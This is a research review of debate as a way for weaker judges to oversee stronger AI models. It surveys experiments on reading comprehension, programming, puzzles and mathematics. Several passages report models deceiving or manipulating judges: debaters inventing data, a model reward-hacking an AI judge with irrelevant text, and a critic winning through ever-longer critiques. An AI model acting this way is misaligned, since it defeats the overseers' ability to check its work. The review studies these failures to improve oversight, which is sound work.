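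All of these rules favour the side with more arguments, which may not be the side that is right. In the August trial, Alice might find 12 accurate sentences about subgroups that did well on the drug, while Bob has only one sentence, which gives the overall counts. A random ranking would favour Alice 12 times out of 13. A judge who understood why the overall counts matter more would do better by ignoring the ranking and reading the sentences.

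### Knowledge as geometry

One way to represent a debater's knowledge is to give the correct side more arguments. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) instead measures how much two debaters' knowledge differs, and compares debate with RLAIF on a single model.

Young treats every possible output as a point in a space with many dimensions. A model's knowledge is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, that contains the outputs the model can represent. An arrow *w* of length 1 points in the direction that the scoring rule rewards. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the projection of *w* onto the model's subspace, which is like the shadow *w* casts on it. If two models pool their knowledge, they can reach every output in the larger subspace that their two subspaces span together.

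Let *K* be the better model's score alone. Let η, the private information value, be the length of the part of *w* that the other model's knowledge adds. This part is at right angles to the better model's subspace, so by Pythagoras the pooled score is √(*K*² + η²). The debate advantage is what pooling adds to the better model's score:

Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the pooled score is about 0.806 and Δ is only about 0.006. If both are 0.6, the pooled score is about 0.849 and Δ is about 0.249. The second case has six times as much private information and about forty times the advantage. When η is much smaller than *K*, Δ is close to η²/(2*K*), so a little private knowledge adds almost nothing. When η is much larger than *K*, Δ is close to η. Young calls the change between these two cases a phase transition, though Δ changes smoothly.

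Adding debaters brings diminishing returns. If models each score 0.5 alone and have nothing in common, two would score 0.71 together, three would score 0.87 and four would score 1. The second model adds 0.21, the third 0.16 and the fourth 0.13. One could stop adding debaters when the next one's contribution falls below the cost of running it.

Young divides the possibilities into three regimes. With shared knowledge, η is 0 and debate has no advantage. With one-sided private knowledge, only one debater knows the better output. With compositional private knowledge, the best output requires information from both debaters. In the August trial, the knowledge would be compositional if Alice knew only that 212 patients on the drug went to hospital and Bob knew only that 219 on placebo did. Neither could tell whether the drug had worked without the other's number.

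Competition can prevent them from doing so. Young models this as a game in which Alice moves first and each debater either contributes its best information or plays to win. Suppose the joint output is worth 1 if both contribute, 0.6 if both play to win and 0.2 if they do different things. Each debater receives this value, plus a bonus λ for playing to win. If λ is 0.5, Bob will contribute if Alice does, since he gets 1 instead of 0.7. But if Alice plays to win, Bob will too, and she gets 1.1 instead of 1. So both play to win, and the output is worth only 0.6. Both contribute if λ is below 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6.

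Young's game, unlike the 2018 protocol, gives the debaters a common interest in a good output. In a zero-sum debate only the verdict counts, so the incentive to withhold information could be stronger than in Young's game. It could also be weaker, because the game gives the bonus to any debater who plays to win, even one whose opponent could expose the omission. In a debate, Alice might lose by hiding the 212 if Bob could point out that she was hiding it. The game shows that strong incentives can ruin a collaboration, but how strong they are in an actual debate depends on whether the opponent and the judge can notice what is missing.

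### What Young's formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the debate pools both models' knowledge and that the judge scores the result perfectly. Young acknowledges that Δ is therefore a ceiling on debate's value. Even as a ceiling, Δ is problematic when one debater knows more than the other.

Young's example of one-sided knowledge is actually two-sided, because each model has relevant knowledge that the other lacks. The example uses three directions at right angles. Model A's knowledge covers the first and second, model B's covers the first and third, and *w* points halfway between the second and third. Each model scores 0.71 alone and they score 1 together, so Δ is 0.29. The knowledge would be one-sided if *w* pointed along the second direction. Model A would then score 1 alone, B would score 0 and the two would score 1 together, so Δ would be 0. By Young's measure, a debater with all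 the relevant knowledge gains nothing from an opponent with less.

This is correct if the judge can score every output perfectly, because the judge could then ask only model A. If only Bob has the August paper, a perfect judge would give his answer full marks without a debate. A real judge may not know that Bob has the paper, or whether he is quoting it fairly. Debate is meant to resolve those doubts, and Δ does not measure how well it does so.

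The paper also overstates how much the advantage can grow. Young measures the difference between two subspaces by principal angles, which run from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for directions with nothing in common. In a special case where all the angles equal θ and *w* projects equally onto both models' directions, η equals *K* tan(θ/2). Because tan 45° is 1, Δ is at most 41% of *K* as θ approaches 90°, rather than growing "without bound" as Young concludes. At θ = 30°, Δ is only 3.5% of *K*. The paper itself proves that the total private information, measured as a sum of squares, cannot exceed 1.

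Outside that case, a small angle does not guarantee a small advantage either. For example, two models' knowledge might each be a single line, with the lines 10° apart and *w* in the same plane, at right angles to the line halfway between them. Each model scores 0.09 alone, but together they span the plane and score 1, because pooling can subtract one model's direction from the other's and scale up the difference. It is hard to think of anything two debaters could say to each other that would correspond to this subtraction and scaling. So a developer cannot judge from the angles alone whether a given pair of models is worth running as debaters. Young writes that nobody has yet studied debaters with different knowledge empirically, although Chen and colleagues had already tested debates between models from different companies.

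If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggested, η and Δ in the formula are both 0, and Young concludes that RLAIF on the single model would do just as well as debate. That conclusion holds only for a judge who already recognises the best answer. In the game with the primes, Alice and Bob could be copies of one model, and Bob's objections would still help a judge who could never have counted the primes. They help because Bob is better than the judge at finding the error, and an experimenter can measure that difference directly by comparing Bob's accuracy with the judge's.

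## Experiments in which the debaters hold a text the judge cannot see

The simplest way to make Bob more accurate than the judge is to let him read a text that the judge cannot. Several research groups have done this with QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Both debaters read the text, so the design guarantees that they are knowledgeable, and the experiments measure how much of their knowledge reaches the judge.

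Most of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and a human judge is unlikely to know them. People who had read a whole story wrote questions about it, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The hard part of the dataset contains the questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but people with unlimited time got right. For a debate, experimenters keep the right answer and one wrong answer, usually the one careful readers found most tempting.

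### Judges who could skim the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers as debaters. For each possible answer to a question about a story, one of them wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short passages from the story to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers. They could see the whole story but had 90 seconds to decide, so the text was only partly hidden from them. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the chosen passages, and the story with both the passages and the arguments.

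The judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the passages were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers in this experiment never answered each other, so the group ran another one with rebuttals, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. With the story and the passages, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also read the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time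 and wrong 20.4% of the time, and after the rebuttals, 72.2% and 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded judges more for abstaining if unsure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments.

One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quote a line in which the ship's machine begs the passengers not to hurt themselves, because its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who cannot see the story cannot check this and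 has to decide which writer to believe.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story they were debating. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words came from the story. The judge could question the debaters. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or asked for another round.

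The scoring rule made judges weigh the value of another round against a penalty for requesting it. A judge who gave the right answer a final probability of *p*, after asking for *t* extra rounds, scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. Saying 50% with no extra rounds scores −1. Saying 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25 if the judge is right and −3.42 if the judge is wrong, so a confident mistake lowers the score far more than a few extra rounds do.

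The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. This 10-point difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because a few of the questions were flawed. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, with a partly different group of people.

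When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 had the whole story but used it poorly. In debates, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

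The judges' scores were worse than their accuracies suggest. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions the average was below −1, so those judges would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping. They were right most of the time, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained.

### Models that argue more persuasively

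In a research update from autumn 2023, the AI company Anthropic reported on debates between copies of its model Claude 2. Its researchers had found that models tended to ignore their opponents, so they had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other's. They trained the debaters by rewarding statements that moved the judge, another version of Claude 2, towards the debater's answer, and trained the judge on the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training.

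A judge who saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time. The wording of the answers may hint at which one is correct, and Michael and colleagues warn that these public-domain stories were probably in the models' training data. Hiding a text from a model is therefore less reliable than hiding it from a person. Debate raised the trained judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points over this baseline. Stronger pairs of debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, but a difference in strength between the two debaters affected the verdicts considerably. This supports the 2018 proposal's requirement that debaters be evenly matched.

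Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models without training them. For each debater's turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of the argument, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the one it rated most convincing. Debates lasted three rounds. Consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had the same amount to read in both formats. Twenty-one human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

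| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a judge who can read the story. For GPT-4-Turbo, debate raises accuracy from 48% to 76%, which closes about 60% of the gap to the 92.5% reached with the story. Human judges who see a debate come close to the estimated accuracy of people who have read the story. So debate can save a judge most of the reading, but a judge with time to read would do at least as well without a debate.

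Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of varying skill, made from four models. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because extra skill helped a debater more when it defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where both debaters can quote from the same text.

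The 10-point lead over consultancy with human judges is a better guide to what an opponent adds than the 22-point lead with a model judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often scores close to 50% in consultancy, however good the arguments are.

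### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues corrected for this by training the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to debate against itself without telling it which answer was right. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. The training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

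During this training, the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 points. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants trained in the same way seem to have quoted less, and they repeated themselves more. Their tricks were also less effective on a different judge, but the debaters' were not. When an opponent can present evidence, making unsupported claims seems to be a poor strategy, even for a debater whose only goal is to win.

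The same experiment separates the things that an opponent contributes:

- With one consultant arguing for one answer, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge rated two consultants separately, one for each answer, and the researchers combined the ratings, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, it was 75%.
- In a debate, where each side could also read and answer the other, it was 77%.

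Seven of the nine points therefore came from hearing both sides, and at most two from the debaters' replies. The judge was as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-turn debates. The judge mostly benefited from having two sets of evidence to compare, whereas in the 2018 proposal lies fail because an opponent refutes them. Refutation could still be useful, since a larger model might be better at it.

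*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (October 2025) evolves the instructions that models debate under, without changing the models themselves. It starts with 35 instructions in seven families, including appeals to logic, appeals to authority and deception. After each tournament, the worse half drops out and a model writes new variants of the rest. One version selects the instructions that win most often. The other selects pairs of instructions that lead the judge to the right answer, which requires an answer key. After 20 generations, the gap between accuracy on the questions used for selection and accuracy on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller in the version that selected for winning.

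This suggests that rewarding debaters for winning does not necessarily produce tricks that work only on familiar questions. But some question sets contained only three, five or ten questions, and with three questions, one changed verdict moves an instruction's accuracy by 33 points. With 100 questions and the middle-sized of three models, selecting for truth worked slightly better than selecting for persuasion. In one run, the deception family, which began with instructions such as "You invent data", overtook the logic family in the last two generations. The paper warns against selecting for persuasion alone because doing so can reward deception.

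### Why the judges of 2022 gained nothing

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not the 2022 judges. First, their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges could not read the story, whereas the 2022 judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

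Later results make the first two reasons less convincing. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The single-turn debates run by Arnesen and colleagues support the same conclusion. However, all of these debaters were models, and models may waste extra rounds that skilled people would use well. Still, the judge's access to the story is the most likely of the three explanations. A judge reading at normal speed can read about a quarter of a 5,000-word story in five minutes, and one who knows where to look needs less time.

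The studies also used different comparisons. The 2022 work tested whether arguments add anything to the passages both sides have already picked out. Michael and colleagues tested whether two debaters are better than one consultant, but not what a judge could do with the quotations alone.

Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotations separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge. The judge was less accurate when the debaters could only argue than when they could also quote the text, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate when the debaters could only quote than when they could do both, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side. This agrees with the 2022 experiments, in which passages from the story helped the judges and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment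 because people find such debates more natural to read, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### What the quote checker contributes

Khan and colleagues check each quotation with a simple program that searches the story for the same words in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it does not. The researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations. They say that without a check like this, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

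The test without quotations supports this only indirectly, because it removed both the quotations and the checker. A test of what the checker adds would let debaters quote freely but leave the quotations unmarked. Marking quotations does not always work, since model judges sometimes believed ones that the checker had marked as unverified.

A match also doesn't show whether a quote has been taken out of context. In the story of the alien ship, someone tells the passengers "You won't be harmed." A debater could quote only "be harmed," and the program would verify it, just as it would verify Alice's sentence about younger patients in the August trial.

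### Knowing the story is not the same as showing it

Honest debaters often failed to do so. When Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer, they found that in 46% of them the honest debater could have made better use of evidence in the story. With 154 debates and 84% accuracy, that is only about 11 debates, but these were mostly experienced competitive debaters with the text in front of them. In 38% of the mistaken debates the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. (A debate could have several faults.)

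Khan and colleagues found the same weakness more often in models. In 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a line from the story that would have settled the question or exposed the opponent's claim. Sometimes it repeated a quotation instead of offering a new one.

These mistakes come from a lack of skill, and better models should make fewer of them. Other failures may be harder to fix. In 26% of the mistaken debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for example because it depended on the general drift of the story. Michael and colleagues foresee a similar difficulty with knowledge that an expert has picked up from thousands of cases, because no single passage contains it. Most QuALITY questions don't have this problem, because a few short quotations are usually enough to settle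 them.

Consultancies failed for a different reason. The judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the mistaken consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. If a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. An opponent who has read the same story removes much of this doubt. This is the clearest benefit of a second knowledgeable debater, and Young's formula does not include it.

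The benefit depends on both debaters having the text. In all of these experiments, both could read the whole story, and the dataset's creators had checked that careful readers could answer the questions from it. This corresponds to Alice and Bob always having the published paper in the August trial. The experimenters never withheld the story from one or both debaters, so their results cannot show how well a debater argues about something it does not know.

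Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On a set of graduate-level science questions, most of which GPT-4 got wrong, they noticed that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively and that the debates did not help the judge. They describe this observation as anecdotal and give no figures.

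## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

Those science questions test a capability gap between the debaters and the judge. The judge reads what the debaters read, so any gain from the debate must come from the debaters' better reasoning or memory. The same setup in the August trial would give Alice, Bob and the judge the published paper, and the debate could only help the judge interpret it.

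A judge who can see the whole problem may be able to solve it alone, so a debate is useful only if it improves on the judge's own answer. This is a much harder test than when the judge has not read the story in question, where almost any relevant quotation helps. Programming problems and logic puzzles best isolate a gap in reasoning between debater and judge, because they require few outside facts.

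### Nine tasks in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. The judge saw the whole problem in five others, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth task added images, which the judge could also see. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

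Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. (For the images, the paper's main text calls the difference significant and its appendix does not.) On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate without a debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with one (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
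- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues regard the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges as the most informative about scalable oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate, and one result at *p* = 0.037 among four judges is not strong evidence.

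The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Half of these involved ambiguous questions, and in one the judge saw the whole question but could not have settled it without verified information from outside.

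The results may be weak partly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference to the judge's accuracy or lowered it. They suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the debate.

### When the debater chooses its side

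In these comparisons, the experimenters assigned the answers. Kenton and colleagues got results for open consultancy and open debate without running new experiments, by selecting the exchanges in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen itself. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time.

In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

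An invented example shows how these effects can offset each other. A model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. After hearing a lone consultant, the judge accepts 76 of the 84 right answers and 14 of the 16 wrong ones, so 78 of its verdicts are correct. After a debate, it accepts 68 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so 76 are correct. The judge is slightly less accurate overall with debate, but a developer who trained the model on these verdicts would reward 8 wrong answers instead of 14.

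When the judge could see the whole problem, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. The case for using debate as a source of rewards therefore depends on how harmful it is to reward a wrong answer compared with failing to reward a right one.

### A critic that may agree

The antagonist in open debate must oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist is right. In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution. Both debaters are copies of one model, and the judge is a weaker model from the same family. The baseline is open consultancy. The proposer's solutions stay the same in every condition, so any difference in the verdicts comes from what else the judge reads.

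The paper covers 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judges were clearly weaker than the debaters at the puzzles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them alone, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. The gaps in programming were smaller. The two larger Qwen models, for instance, solved 74% and 65% of the problems.

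*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later forum post about the same work, adds results for three pairs of models on olympiad mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each condition. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
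|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
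| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on programming and puzzles in three of the five pairs. The other two showed no significant gain, though the samples were too small to rule out a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points.

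Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the wording of the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. Under these instructions, the judge sometimes invented errors in correct programs. With simpler instructions, its macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debate hardly changed, so debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so the puzzle gains may also be too high.

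Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the improvement. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second consultant, which solved each problem independently and defended its own answer. The second consultant did not significantly change the larger judge's performance, and it lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### Fewer wrong answers approved

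Debate helped mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs where debate helped, false approvals were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the judges rejected about as many right answers. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts. Judging by the accuracies in the forum post, false approvals fell by about 24 to 28 points as a share of wrong answers alone. On the programming problems, about 26 of every 100 answers from the larger Qwen model were wrong, and the judge approved roughly seven fewer of them after a debate than after consultancy.

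For training, it is more valuable for a judge to approve fewer wrong answers than to reject fewer right ones. Approving a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

A critique can also correct a judge that rejects too many right answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answers to the puzzles, it rejected many that were right. Adding a critique raised its approval rate by 33 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

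In a comment on the forum post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of macro-F1. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, and macro-F1 gives a judge that nearly always returns the same verdict a lower score than one that varies its verdicts, even if both are guessing. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score if they guessed at random but said "correct" as often as the real ones. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, the random judges scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so this effect explains only about one point of debate's 14-point advantage. Plain accuracy was also higher in debate, by 7.6 points for this pair and by about 11 for each of the puzzle pairs.

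### When a critic helps

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not always enough to make debate helpful. In all five pairs on programming and puzzles, the debater model solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but classified between 76% and 91% of solutions correctly. Debate helped in only three of the pairs.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the three successful pairs from the rest. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. They compare the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge sees only the answer. The critic was clearly ahead in the three successful pairs, ahead by only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair, and slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair.

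A further test supports the idea that debate helps more when the critic is more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the programming debates of the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. This judge scored 0.80 when it saw only the answer, compared with 0.66 for the smaller judge. After a debate it scored 0.84, almost the same as the smaller judge's 0.83, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points, which was not significant.

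To see whether judges checked the critiques, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairs, the judge did so in at least 88% of these verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. When a critic was present, these two judges often summarised what each side had said, as if reconciling two accounts.

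The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a judge that did check. The problem asks for a tree (a branching network) with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected requests only when *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and gave a case the program would handle wrongly, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The judge worked out that the minimum for three nodes is 5 and rejected the program.

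In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the proposer's program was right for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed at *n* = 0, and the critic pointed out exactly where the error was. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for *n* = 0 described a special case that was not in the program, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. The critic had found the error, but the judge could not or did not run the simple check needed to confirm it.

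Unlike these judges, those of 2024 did no better when they reasoned for themselves. The best judges of 2026 are much stronger models, so their own checks are probably more reliable.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a law. The pairs also cannot separate the two conditions, because the critic had no useful lead in either of the pairs where the judge stopped checking. A test would need pairs in which the critic is much better than the judge but the judge does not check, and pairs in which the judge checks but the critic has no useful lead.

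### Checking or copying

In the successful pairs, a judge that had seen the critique scored within three points of the critic. The scores would probably be this close whether the judge checked every objection carefully or merely copied the critic's verdict.

In the later version of the post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Recall would likely drop somewhat even without copying, because problems that fool the critic are harder than average, and because the judge and critic come from the same family of models and may have the same blind spots. But a judge that is right less than half the time when the critic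 is wrong offers little protection against a bad critic.

If the judge only copies the critic, a developer could leave out the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. This would be fine with an honest critic, but debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether the stronger model is honest. The critic in these experiments was not rewarded for misleading the judge. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the format was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. Their experiments show that a weak judge can benefit from a good-faith critique by a stronger model, but do not test whether it can cope with a critic that is trying to win.

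Further argument between the debaters did not help either. In the three successful pairs, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges that saw the full debate, and the two groups reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. So one solution, one critique and one verdict may be enough when developers need only a label. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to models that have not been trained to debate.

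### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

On mathematics, the measured benefit of debate depended heavily on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat open consultancy by about 6 points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. Qwen3-4B did better with the answer alone than with a debate. In both cases the proposer's defence had made the judge perform worse, and the critic at most reversed that loss. Only the larger Qwen pair scored higher in debate than in either one-sided condition.

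Math problems with a single final answer are also a poor test of criticism, because models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps. A critic may then find a real flaw in a solution whose final answer is correct. If the judge rejects the answer because of that flaw, the decision counts as an error under the answer key.

Experimenters use visible problems so that they can score judges exactly, but the answer key may be wrong, and such errors can reverse a result. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to do serious harm, with judges approving 90% of wrong answers instead of 30%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to mismatches between the tasks and their tests. One task required a value for each day in a range that included both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test expected nine. An automated review found at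 least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

### Training with a critic

Once developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem.

Their 2026 study measures how much a critic helps. The model in training was of the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of a selective American high-school competition. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The model began slightly below this level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of training it:

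| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key, but this is only about two percentage points. Its more important advantage was that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of the training. Under RLAIF, her rewards kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She had learned to influence the judge with text that had nothing to do with the mathematics, and the judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train too long.

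Some of this stability may come from slower learning. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both changes would tend to delay reward hacking as well as progress. But slower learning does not obviously explain debate's higher peak. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the peak is truly higher, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

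The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by setting limits of 50 to 150 words, although a short limit can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. They think training with debate will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

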